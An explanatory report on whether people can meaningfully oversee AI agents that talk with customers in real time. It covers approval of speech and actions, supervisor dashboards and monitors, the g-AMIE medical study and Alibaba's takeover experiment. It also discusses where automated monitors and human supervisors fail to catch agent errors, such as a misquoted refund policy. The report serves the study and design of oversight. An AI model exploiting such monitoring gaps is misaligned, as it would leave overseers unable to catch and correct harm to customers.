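# Can humans meaningfully oversee AI that acts at conversational speed?

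## What does it mean to oversee a live AI conversation?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when the risk of harm calls for it. Engineers and regulators developed most of their ideas about oversight for aircraft, weapons and software that sorts applications for loans, jobs or benefits. Companies now also let AI systems talk to customers by phone and in chat, where a reply usually reaches the customer before anyone else has seen it. The definition fits these conversations as well as the older uses.

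In an invented example, a customer rings his broadband company about a $120 charge for a router that he says he posted back. The call is answered by a conversational agent, an AI system that talks with people live and can also act on the company's behalf. (Call centres also call their human staff "agents", but here the word always means the AI.) The agent looks up his account and finds that the router arrived twenty days after the contract ended. It tells the customer that he had thirty days to return it, although the company's limit is fourteen, and offers to refund the $120. The customer happily accepts.

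The supervisor is responsible for the agent's calls while they happen. She has this call and eleven others on her screen, and she is reading one of the others. A monitor, which is software that can raise an alert or stop the agent, also checks each conversation. The supervisor's job is new enough that vendors are still inventing titles for it. When Cresta, which makes contact-centre software, launched a product for this work, Smart Customer Service's *Cresta Launches Agent Operations Center* described a new role of "AI Supervisor", an expert who guides agents or joins their conversations.

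### Before, during and after

A person could oversee the billing call at any of three stages. Under prior approval, they would check the sentence about thirty days, or the refund, before it takes effect. Under live supervision, they would follow the call and could step in while it continues, without approving each reply first. Under after-the-fact review, they would read the transcript that evening.

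People often describe these arrangements as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but use both phrases loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the first phrase to separate traditions in aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human input helps to train the model. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a cleaner distinction. A person is in the loop if the process produces nothing until they act, and on the loop if the system produces its output by default but they can prevent, change or override it.

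The practical difference appears when the supervisor isn't paying attention. A refund that needs her signature is delayed, but one that she has thirty seconds to veto goes through. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation puts these two designs on neighbouring steps, as though one were only slightly more automatic than the other.

On this account, prior approval puts a person in the loop, while live supervision and after-the-fact review both put a person on it. A reviewer who reads the transcript in the evening can usually change only how the agent handles later calls. But Baum and Laux distinguish being in the loop from being on it by whether the person can act before the particular output takes effect, however long after the call that is. If the refund leaves the company's bank at midnight, someone reading the transcript at six that evening can still stop it, hours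 after the customer hung up. That reader can't stop the sentence about thirty days, because it took effect when the customer heard it.

One call can contain several kinds of oversight at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. On the billing call, a large refund might need a person's approval, while the conversation continues unless someone interrupts. A single spoken sentence may be closer to the emergency braking, because it can be over before anyone has time to stop it.

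People can also do some of the work of oversight before a call begins. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. If its owner approves every message, she defeats the purpose of having it, and if she looks only at overall patterns, she sees too little of what it does in her name. They argue that she should set rules, limits and conditions for escalation (passing a matter to a person) in advance, and revise them after inspecting the results. For the broadband company, this might mean capping refunds and listing topics that the agent must hand over. Such rules determine which sentences and refunds a person gets to see, and when. Baum and colleagues present them as a complement to live intervention and later review.

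### The supervisor's controls

Product documentation gives a fair idea of what a supervisor can do during a call, though it is no evidence of how well people do it. In UltraCart's *AI supervisor*, the manual for one e-commerce company's phone software, every live call appears as a card on a grid. The card shows the agent's name, the length of the call, a coloured badge for its "health", and a preview of the latest turn. Selecting a card opens the running transcript, and from there the supervisor has these options:

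- She can listen. The software adds her to the call on mute, and neither the customer nor the agent hears her. She cannot do this if she is already on another call.
- She can send the agent private guidance, which UltraCart calls a whisper. She types an instruction, such as "check the return limit before refunding", and the software feeds it into the agent's context. The agent may use it in its next reply.
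- She can take over, replacing the agent in the middle of the call. In the gentler version the agent tells the customer that a person is joining and then leaves, which takes a few seconds. If it has not left after about 14 seconds, the software offers to force it off. In the abrupt version the agent drops out at once.

The manual lists no separate button for ending the call. To end it, a supervisor disconnects the agent, which puts her on the line, and then finishes the call herself. She can still read the transcript afterwards until she closes it.

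Of these, only the grid covers all twelve calls. The transcript, the listening and the takeover each apply to one call at a time, so her oversight depends heavily on how she picks the call. Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* describes software that monitors the agent's conversations and escalates some of them to human supervisors under rules the company configures. Google Cloud's *User guide* has the administrator test the set-up by calling the agent, expressing negative sentiments, and watching the call appear on the dashboard. UltraCart computes its badge from the rhythm of turns and the age of the call, and links the red badge to long silences, signs of distress and a looping agent. It tells supervisors to treat the badge as a hint.

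The billing call would trigger none of these signals. It moves quickly, and the customer is happy because he is getting $120 that he is not entitled to under the policy. To catch the mistake, a monitor would have to compare the policy the agent quoted with the real one.

### What the agent says and what it does

The supervisor has different remedies for the agent's statement and for the refund it began. The company can correct the statement if the customer is still on the line or if it is willing to call him back, but by then he may have acted on it, perhaps by telling his bank to drop a dispute over the charge. The company can often hold the refund until a person has reviewed it, or reverse it the next day.

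This rule of thumb has exceptions on both sides. If the agent reads out another customer's address, a correction can't undo the disclosure. Some actions are just as final, such as deleting an account with no backup. What the agent says can also depend on what it does. Suppose the agent says "I've refunded you" while the payment is still in a queue, and the supervisor then blocks the payment. She has prevented the wrong action but made the agent's statement false. An agent whose actions wait for approval therefore needs to describe them as requests.

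Holding actions for review is therefore the more promising way for a person to intervene, because it gives them time without interrupting the conversation. It doesn't help with a wrong answer that triggers no action. If the customer had asked about the return limit before posting the router, the agent's answer of "thirty days" would have caused harm with no refund for anyone to hold.

### When oversight is meaningful

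The word "meaningful" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the common response to worries was to insist on a human in or on the loop. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* recounts that writers began to ask for *meaningful* control because involving a human guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, distinguishes meaningful from effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Oversight is meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality. It is effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, also uses the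 word "effective".

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms. For a phone call that seems right, because a supervisor who never changes how any call turns out is a formality. The paper names four conditions an overseer must meet. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) restates them in plain language: she needs the means to step in, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it, control over her own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly.

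The first is causal power. The supervisor on the billing call has causal power over the refund while the payment is pending, and over the rest of the conversation through the takeover button. She has none over a sentence the customer has already heard. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference. A whisper that arrives after the agent has finished its answer is nearly one.

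This call goes wrong at what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, which is access to the relevant facts. To catch the mistake, the supervisor would have to be looking at the right card, see the words "thirty days", and know that the limit is fourteen. If her screen works like UltraCart's, the preview shows only the most recent turn, so the customer's "thank you" replaces the mistake almost immediately. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to do the job, not perfect knowledge. They list automation bias as one of the things that erode epistemic access. It is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its silence, over contrary evidence.

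For Sterz and colleagues, self-control depends on the job as well as the person's character. If overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, they say, the oversight is ineffective, and the fault lies at least partly in the job. Speed alone doesn't rule out self-control. They count a worker who slams a stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures someone, as having made a real decision. That is encouraging for a supervisor who has to act fast, but the worker can see the robot's arm coming, while a supervisor gets no such warning before an AI misquotes a return policy.

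The last condition is fitting intentions. The supervisor has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for the customer and everyone else involved. Her employer can unintentionally undermine this motive, for example by judging her on how few calls she takes away from the agent. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear example from outside conversation. The EDPS recounts that staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but management set volume targets, and many employees passed the notices along without a proper review.

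Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. Conversely, a supervisor who could not have known about the thirty days is not to blame for them, even if her job description makes her responsible. Gaube and colleagues call it an illusion of human control when an organisation gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so.

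These conditions all concern the person at the screen. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) look at the whole arrangement of people and machines, and set two conditions. The first is tracking, which means that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would change if either did. They illustrate failure with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Suppose the broadband company shortened its limit from thirty days to fourteen last spring, and the agent still quotes thirty. The agent does not track the company's policy, even though its answers were right before the change. A monitor meant to catch wrong answers fails in the same way as the classifier if it reacts to angry voices.

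Tracking does not require the reasons to be good. An agent that faithfully carried out a company's wish to deflect valid claims could satisfy it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful control may still pursue bad goals.

Their second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may hold them to account for it. They describe how a military system can fail this test. The programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will handle them, while the commanders know that they are responsible but overestimate the system. The broadband company could easily end up in the same position if its engineers know that the agent sometimes quotes old policies but trust the supervisor to notice, while the supervisor knows that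 she is responsible for the calls but believes that the agent looks up the current policy every time. Tracing would then fail because no one person understands both the agent's limits and their own responsibility.

Tracing can pick out someone who was not present during the call. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink, and by the same reasoning the manager who gave one supervisor twelve calls may bear more of the responsibility for the $120 than the supervisor does. Tracking can also hold with nobody watching, if people set up the agent well. An arrangement could therefore meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirements even if its live supervisor contributes nothing. By contrast, a person has to meet the four conditions to oversee anything.

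For a live conversation, the two accounts boil down to five questions:

1. Would a person find out about the problem while there was still something to do about it?
2. Could that person then change the outcome, by correcting what the agent said or by holding or reversing what it did?
3. Would an ordinary employee, several hours into a shift and under the employer's actual targets, really do so?
4. If the policy or the facts of the case were different, would the agent behave differently, and would the monitor notice if it did not?
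5. Is there someone who both understands how the agent fails and knows that they answer for it?

The first three concern the supervisor, and the last two concern the system around her. None of them has a fixed threshold. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting needs. A conversation that could lead to a router being wrongly refunded plainly needs less than one about someone's medication.

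## Can a person approve what the AI says before it is said?

A person cannot approve each sentence before the AI says it without making the call feel unnatural. The fastest voice agents begin to answer in under half a second, and a person needs several times as long to notice a problem, decide what to do and press a button. Prior approval becomes practical when a company limits it to actions, such as refunds, or to one kind of statement that the agent must leave to a person.

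### How short the pause is

People take turns very quickly in conversation. Stivers and colleagues compared ten languages in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) and found that speakers of all ten avoid talking over each other and keep silences short. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the average gap between a yes-or-no question and its answer was 208 milliseconds, with language averages ranging from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. A newer comparison of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average gap of only 59 milliseconds.

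People take at least about 200 milliseconds to react to a signal they are expecting, and well over a second to compose a sentence from scratch. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* explains that speakers can reply as quickly as they do only because they start planning while the other person is still talking. A supervisor can't prepare her decision early in the same way, because she may well guess that the agent is about to quote a return limit, but not that it will quote the wrong one.

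Voice models now come close to human timing. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists the "time to first audio", the delay before the first sound of a reply. In December 2026 it was 0.39 seconds for Google's Gemini 4 Live, 0.81 for xAI's Grok Voice 3.0, and 1.24 to 1.34 for OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, depending on the set-up. Some models are much slower, and one takes almost nine seconds. But a single model's delay can shrink quickly. On its high setting, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 went from 2.33 seconds in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) to 1.14 in December.

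In *Interaction Models*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports a pause of 0.40 seconds for its own research model. These numbers depend a good deal on the test. Thinking Machines measured 0.57 seconds for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on that model's minimal setting, while Artificial Analysis reports 0.96 seconds for the same setting. So 0.4 seconds is a fair but imprecise figure for the fast end of the market.

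### Where a check could sit

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how the company's voice products have changed. The first generation used three models in sequence. One transcribed the user's speech, another wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. Because the reply existed as text before anyone heard it, a company could hold it until a person approved it. The next generation handled audio in a single model but waited for the user to fall silent before answering, so there was still a definite point between question and answer.

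GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. It can start talking, stop, keep listening or interrupt at many points in each second. Thinking Machines' model repeatedly takes in 200 milliseconds of input and produces 200 milliseconds of output. At 150 words a minute, 200 milliseconds of speech is half a word.

Someone placed between such a model and the loudspeaker would have no finished sentence to approve, because the model would still be producing it and the customer might say something that changes how it ends. An answer can also become outdated while the supervisor reads it. If the customer adds "actually, I posted it in March" during that time, she is approving a reply to a question that he has changed.

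Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the ChatGPT display and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems still work on discrete messages, so a server has to reconstruct these from the overlapping speech. The newest message's wording, timing and attributed speaker can change as more audio arrives, and the server finalises the message only when the attribution looks reliable. A supervisor who reads along therefore gets either a transcript that may change or one that arrives late.

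Not every current voice agent works this way. In *Introducing Eleven Realtime*, Kim (2026) presents a family of ElevenLabs voice models that uses a cascade, and Artificial Analysis measured the larger of the two models at 0.57 seconds. OpenAI notes in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) that developers using GPT-Live-1 can also build around turn boundaries. So a company can still have a checkpoint without using a slow model, but the problem is finding a person who can use it in time.

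Full-duplex models are nevertheless spreading into customer service. OpenAI opened a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers on November 19 for use in websites, apps and customer-service systems, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

### How quickly a person can step in

The nearest measured case is drivers taking back control from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. Take-over time was measured from a take-over request or the appearance of a hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average was 2.72 seconds. The fastest condition averaged 0.69 seconds, and the slowest, in an experiment that gave drivers a sixty-second countdown, averaged 19.79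 seconds.

People use the time they have, which helps explain the slow result. Drivers given more time to take over took 1.35 seconds longer on average, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they spent the extra time checking mirrors and settling into position. Drivers using a handheld device took 1.33 seconds longer, and drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. A supervisor who is busy with another call may be slowed in a similar way, and one who rarely intervenes may always respond as slowly as a beginner.

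Even for driving, 2.72 seconds may be an underestimate. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the averages left out drivers who never reacted. The studies also timed a driver's first response whether or not it was the right one. Zhang and colleagues decline to specify a safe time budget. Of the earlier reviews they discuss, one treats anything under seven seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver, and another treats ten seconds as adequate.

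A supervisor's task is easier than a driver's in one respect, because she may already have her hand on the mouse, whereas drivers can take longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to work out what is happening. Most of her task is harder. A driver who sees a stopped lorry knows at once what it means, but the supervisor has to hear a sentence, understand it and compare it with a return policy, perhaps without any warning that the sentence might be a problem. She also has eleven other calls. She would probably need more than three seconds, so that figure is a useful best case.

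### What gets through in three seconds

An agent speaking at 150 words a minute says 2.5 words a second, so the customer hears 2.5 words for every second the supervisor takes to step in.

| Time to step in | Words spoken meanwhile | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 seconds | 2 | Drivers braking at a red stop sign, in one experiment |
| 2.7 seconds | 7 | Average across the driving studies |
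| 3 seconds | 7 or 8 | Best-case figure for a supervisor |
| 7 seconds | 17 or 18 | Least that a fully distracted driver needs, in one review |
| 10 seconds | 25 | Adequate time for a driver, in another review |

Suppose the agent on the billing call says, "You had thirty days to return it, so I can refund the full $120 today." The supervisor starts to react when she hears "thirty days", but takes three seconds to cut the agent off. By then the customer has also heard "to return it, so I can refund the", which is enough to promise a refund.

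A supervisor who hears the AI agent at the same moment as the customer can't stop the words that alert her. Reacting faster only lets her cut off more of what follows. A short reply may be over before she can react, since the average turn in human conversation lasts just under two seconds.

Prior approval would let a supervisor stop a reply before the customer hears it, but the customer would wait longer for every reply. Adding three seconds to a 0.4-second pause makes it more than eight times as long, and three seconds is enough only if the reply is short enough to judge at a glance. If a supervisor reads 240 words a minute and needs one more second to decide, the customer would wait about nine seconds for a thirty-word reply. Over twenty such replies, approval would add nearly three minutes to the call.

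The reviewer would also have to stay on this one call, because the next reply could be ready at any moment. The company would therefore have to pay a person to sit through every conversation it bought the AI to handle.

### Delaying the audio

Radio stations have long broadcast many phone-in programmes several seconds late so that a producer can cut an obscenity before it reaches the audience. This works because the host and the caller still talk to each other without a delay, and only the listeners, who aren't taking part, hear them late. On a service call, the customer is both the caller and the audience, so the same delay would hold up the conversation.

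A company could still delay the agent's speech so that the supervisor hears it immediately and the customer hears it five seconds later. This differs from prior approval because the agent's words go out unless she stops them. Five seconds is well over the time the average driver needed to react, and it would let her stop "thirty days" before the customer hears it.

But the customer would wait 5.4 seconds for every answer, and the delay would ruin much of what makes a full-duplex agent pleasant to talk to. An encouraging "mm-hmm" would arrive five seconds late, in the middle of another sentence. If the customer interrupted, the agent would stop at once, but the customer would still hear the five seconds of speech already on its way. The software could discard that speech, but then it would also have to correct the agent's record of the conversation, which would contain words the customer never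 heard.

The delay gives the supervisor time to react only if she is listening. A radio producer listens to one programme, but the supervisor on the billing call was reading a different conversation when the mistake happened. A delay seems better suited to long one-way passages, such as an agent reading the terms of a contract, where the customer waits once at the beginning and one person can follow along.

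### Approving drafts in text chat

Written chat gives a supervisor more time, because customers who have chatted with human staff are used to waiting while somebody types. Typing a thirty-word reply at forty words a minute takes 45 seconds. On the assumptions above, a supervisor could read the AI's draft and send it in about nine seconds. Customers can therefore get replies faster when a supervisor approves every AI message than when a person types each reply.

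The draft also isn't sent until she approves it, so she has time to look up the return limit and change "thirty" to "fourteen". The customer only waits slightly longer. Most of the cost is staffing, because although the AI saves her the typing, she still has to read and judge every message, including the ones that are fine.

Some medical services use looser arrangements. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth platform Alan Health. The platform assigns every conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate each reply within fifteen minutes and can edit replies or take over. That limit is workable for a written exchange, which patients can leave and return to, but most phone calls about a router would end sooner. If the patient reads a reply before the doctor has rated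 it, the doctor is reviewing it soon afterwards, not approving it in advance. Vedadi and colleagues object that the number of available clinicians limits how far such schemes can grow.

### Holding the refund while the talk continues

Agents already pause when they use software tools, for example to look up an account or issue a refund, and a person might use that pause to approve the action. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how long the pause lasts. The researchers collected 100 spoken requests from twelve people, including hesitations and changes of mind, and played them to six voice systems. The systems had to do tasks such as searching for flights, changing payment details and exchanging orders. The tools were mock-ups that responded instantly, so the timings leave out the delays of a real company's software.

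On average, the systems made their first tool call 0.6 to 6.0 seconds after the speaker finished and began the substantive answer after 4.3 to 10.1 seconds. The difference between the two averages is roughly two seconds for Gemini Live 3.1, three for GPT-Realtime, and six or seven for Grok and for a cascade of three models. These figures are rough because some requests needed several tool calls in a row.

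The average driver could hit the brakes within most of those intervals, but a supervisor would struggle to read a refund request, open the account and compare two dates in that time. In one test, the speaker asked the agent to convert some money, switch the account that paid a credit card bill, and check the card's benefits. Gemini Live 3.1 made its first tool call after 2.43 seconds and was giving its answer by 3.92 seconds, so a supervisor would have had about a second and a half to object to the change of account.

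Sometimes the AI acts before the person has finished the request. In the five systems for which Lin and colleagues give a rate, between 11% and 42% of tool calls began while the person was still speaking. One speaker asked for flights to Rome and then corrected himself to Milan, but Gemini Live 3.1 had sent a search for flights to Rome 2.27 seconds before he finished. Booking the wrong flight this way would be expensive. Even the best system, GPT-Realtime, handled only 59% of requests with a correction like this. Making the agent wait until the speaker has finished would prevent some of these errors before a human reviewer got involved.

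A supervisor listening to the call can also miss the agent's actions. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken response to 22 of the 100 requests, yet it called tools in 86% of those cases. An approval step therefore has to be built into the software that carries out the action.

Because the natural pause is too short, the company has to make the software wait for a person. Whether the conversation can continue normally depends on what the agent does during that wait. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models*, describe an NVIDIA system that spends about a second saying something like "Let me pull that up" and then stays silent until the result comes back. They trained it on tool calls that take about a second. If a person took thirty seconds to approve a refund, the customer would hear about thirty seconds of silence.

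Other designs handle delays better. Uberti and Malkani explain that in GPT-Live, a slow tool call delays its own result but not the speech. Thinking Machines' model keeps answering follow-up questions while a second model works in the background. For an agent like this, waiting for a person's approval is in effect another slow tool call. Full-duplex design therefore makes it easier for a person to approve the agent's actions, though harder to approve its speech.

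Uberti and Malkani warn, however, that the voice model can keep the exchange going only briefly and can't hide a long delay. On the billing call, the agent might fill half a minute by confirming the customer's address and asking whether he has any other equipment to return. After that, it would need to tell him that the refund is awaiting approval and that he will get a message.

The company also has to decide what the approver sees. When Thinking Machines' model hands over a task, it passes on the full conversation, which is too much to read in thirty seconds. A bare "Refund $120, returned within 30 days" is too little, because it presents the agent's mistake as fact. A useful summary would show the contract's end date, the router's arrival date and the actual fourteen-day limit side by side.

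Not every action needs a person's approval. OpenAI's sample code for connecting GPT-Live-1 to Codex, its coding agent, gives Codex read-only access and sets it never to ask for approval. These settings make sense together because with read-only access, Codex can't make changes that a person would need to approve. It could still read out something private, so a company with sensitive records might want to restrict some lookups.

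This method causes less delay and less work than approving speech, because the customer waits only for the actions that the company has chosen to hold, and staff read a handful of requests instead of every sentence. The approvers would also have real errors to find. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, GPT-Realtime completed just 60% of the tasks with exactly the right tools and details, and no other system did better. Newer models may improve on that, and Thinking Machines reports 68% for its own on the same benchmark. But approving actions would not stop spoken errors such as the "thirty days."

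### Leaving the advice to a doctor

Vedadi and colleagues, most of them at Google, have applied the same idea to individual medical advice. Their system, g-AMIE (for "guardrailed Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer"), interviews a patient by text chat but must not give such advice. They define it as a diagnosis for that patient, or a recommendation of treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes to suit that patient's needs. A doctor has to authorise the advice, but does so after the interview, so the chat can run at its own speed.

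g-AMIE interviews the patient in three phases. It first asks about the complaint and the patient's history until it can draw up a preliminary list of diagnoses. It then asks questions to help choose between them, without revealing the list. Finally, it summarises what it has learned, invites corrections, and explains that a doctor will see the transcript. When one patient asked whether the complaint could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and said that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

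A second AI model checks every reply for individual advice and revises it if necessary before the patient sees it. The researchers allowed at most three revisions per turn to keep the chat moving. After the interview, the system writes a structured medical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. The doctor sees both beside the transcript in what the researchers call a "clinician cockpit", edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

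To test this, the researchers used sixty invented cases. An actor played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two human groups had twenty clinicians each, who were also barred from giving advice and wrote the same kinds of notes and messages as g-AMIE. Twenty doctors with more experience then oversaw the work, without knowing whether a person or the AI had conducted the interview. Another nineteen doctors rated the results.

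| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Overseer accepted the message, edited or not | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after oversight | 68% | 35% | 43% |

The agent also covered 64% of the warning signs that examiners thought important, compared with 40% and 52% in the human groups. Raters found no case in which g-AMIE had definitely broken the ban on giving advice, although they sometimes found it hard to say what counted as advice. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AI consultations, they agreed on 80% of them.

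The comparison somewhat favors the AI. Doctors normally give advice while they interview a patient, and the clinicians had no training in this unusual format or in consulting by text. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates the clinicians' performance. The patients were also actors. The experiment is stronger evidence that an agent can withhold a defined kind of statement than that it interviews patients better than doctors do.

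The overseeing doctors' contribution is less clear. They judged that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed clinically significant edits, so they were not approving the notes automatically. But the independent raters found no significant improvement in diagnoses or treatment plans after the edits. The edits failed to improve the diagnosis in 93% of g-AMIE's cases and made it worse in 22% of all its cases. Raters approved of the overseer's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases.

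Vedadi and colleagues suspect that this is partly because doctors rate notes by standards, such as brevity, that may not suit notes written by an AI. They also report that the overseers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. Even so, the experiment gives stronger evidence that an accountable doctor can review the AI's advice before it reaches the patient than that this review improves the advice.

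Oversight saves a modest amount of staff time. Overseeing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as doctors had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. Doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the human clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were wordier. They also found the editing hard work.

The broadband company could adopt a similar rule, but the rule would have to cover more than advice about one customer's case. A ban modelled on g-AMIE's would allow "Our return limit is thirty days" because it is a general statement. The company would have to stop the agent from stating return limits at all, or from saying whether a customer qualifies for a refund. The agent would then take down the dates and the tracking number, and tell the customer that someone would write to him that evening.

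The customer would be much less likely to hear the wrong limit, but he would also hang up without an answer. A patient may be used to waiting a few hours for a doctor's opinion, but a customer who rang about $120 might ring again, leaving the company with two calls to supervise.

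## What happened when people supervised live AI conversations?

In a large experiment on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, people took over about 65% of the AI conversations they supervised. In two medical trials, doctors hardly ever stepped in. These studies measured how often people intervened and what happened next, but none included conversations the AI handled without a supervisor, so they can't show how much worse things would have gone without one.

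### Taking over from Taobao's agent

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that Taobao's owner, Alibaba, ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise a conversational agent, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The data cover 680,676 written chats.

The agent was meant only for standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats. It worked out what the customer wanted, asked follow-up questions and applied the company's decision trees. Its supervisors were remote gig workers, paid per chat, who kept answering other customers while the agent talked to its own. On average, a worker had about three chats open at once.

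Alibaba knew that the workers couldn't watch everything, so it added two monitors. One checked for signs that a customer was frustrated or had begun to doubt whoever was answering. The other checked for requests that the agent couldn't handle, such as when the customer changed the subject. An alert from either monitor passed the chat to the worker. She could also take over before any alert, and after a takeover she had to finish the chat herself.

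Wang and colleagues give an example chat in which a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no problem with it. The worker who took over asked for the order number, found that the customer's claim had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest. The customer had already received the agent's wrong answer, but the worker corrected the problem before the chat ended.

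Alibaba assigned workers at random, so the overall result for these standardised chats is fairly solid. Chats were about 15% shorter with the agent, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week rose by about two percentage points, which could be chance. Wang and colleagues found a clearer rise of 2.5 percentage points when they repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day.

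To measure the effect of the takeovers, the researchers paired 11,069 supervised chats with similar chats that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The comparisons in this table are with those human-handled chats.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover after a technical alert | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
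| Takeover after an emotional alert | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Takeover on the worker's own initiative | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| No takeover | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

(Wang and colleagues give the saving in the last row as 64.6%, because they read a logarithmic coefficient directly as a percentage. That shortcut is harmless for small changes but exaggerates a large drop. The exact conversion is 48%, and it also turns their 19.1%, 40.8% and 9.5% for the other rows into 21%, 50% and 10%.)

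Takeovers after a technical alert were the most common kind of intervention, and they worked well. Customers waited longer but were about as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout, and they were no more likely to return.

About four in five takeovers followed an alert from the monitoring software. In the rest, a worker decided for herself that the chat needed her. This isn't surprising, since the workers were talking to other customers, but it means that the 65% mainly measures how often the software raised an alert.

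The chats that nobody took over are harder to interpret. Customers rated them far lower than comparable human chats but were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent solved the problems but communicated less well than a person. Some of these customers may also have been unhappy without the monitors or the worker noticing.

All three measures would miss the mistake on the billing call, because the customer was happy and had no reason to phone again. In Alibaba's data, a chat in which the agent gave away money against company policy would probably have counted as a success.

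### Did people take over too late?

Takeovers after an emotional alert went worst, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the alerts' timing. Emotional alerts tended to come late in the chat, after the customer's annoyance had built up, while technical alerts and takeovers that workers started themselves came much earlier. They argue that by the time a worker joined an emotional chat, she saw little hope of rescuing it and so made less effort. They compare this to learned helplessness, the psychological theory that people stop trying once they learn that trying does no good.

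The workers' behaviour partly fits this account. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional alert, compared with about 10 after other takeovers. Wang and colleagues also had a language model score the workers' messages, and checked a sample of the scores against human judgments. The model classed workers as proactive in 44% of the emotional chats and about 57% of the others. By its scores, workers in the emotional chats also asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, but showed just as much empathy.

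These differences are modest, though, and one message fewer out of ten hardly amounts to giving up. Wang and colleagues also treat workers' smaller share of the rounds in emotional chats (43%, compared with 65% after technical alerts) as a sign of low effort, but a late takeover lowers that share however hard the worker tries. Judging from the averages, the agent had gone through about seven rounds before an emotional takeover and three or four before the others, and workers then went through just over five in each case.

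Pay may also have mattered. Wang and colleagues report that workers could earn a quality bonus on chats the agent could not handle, but were paid only by volume for standardised ones. Those terms could explain why a worker would want to finish a chat that looked lost and start the next. They applied to every takeover, though, so they can't explain why the emotional ones went worse than the rest.

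The larger problem is that Alibaba randomised the workers but not the kinds of takeover. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching each supervised chat to a human-handled one with the same kind of issue, a similar customer, a worker with a similar record, and a first message of similar tone and urgency. This makes the chats comparable at the start, but it doesn't account for what happens after the first message.

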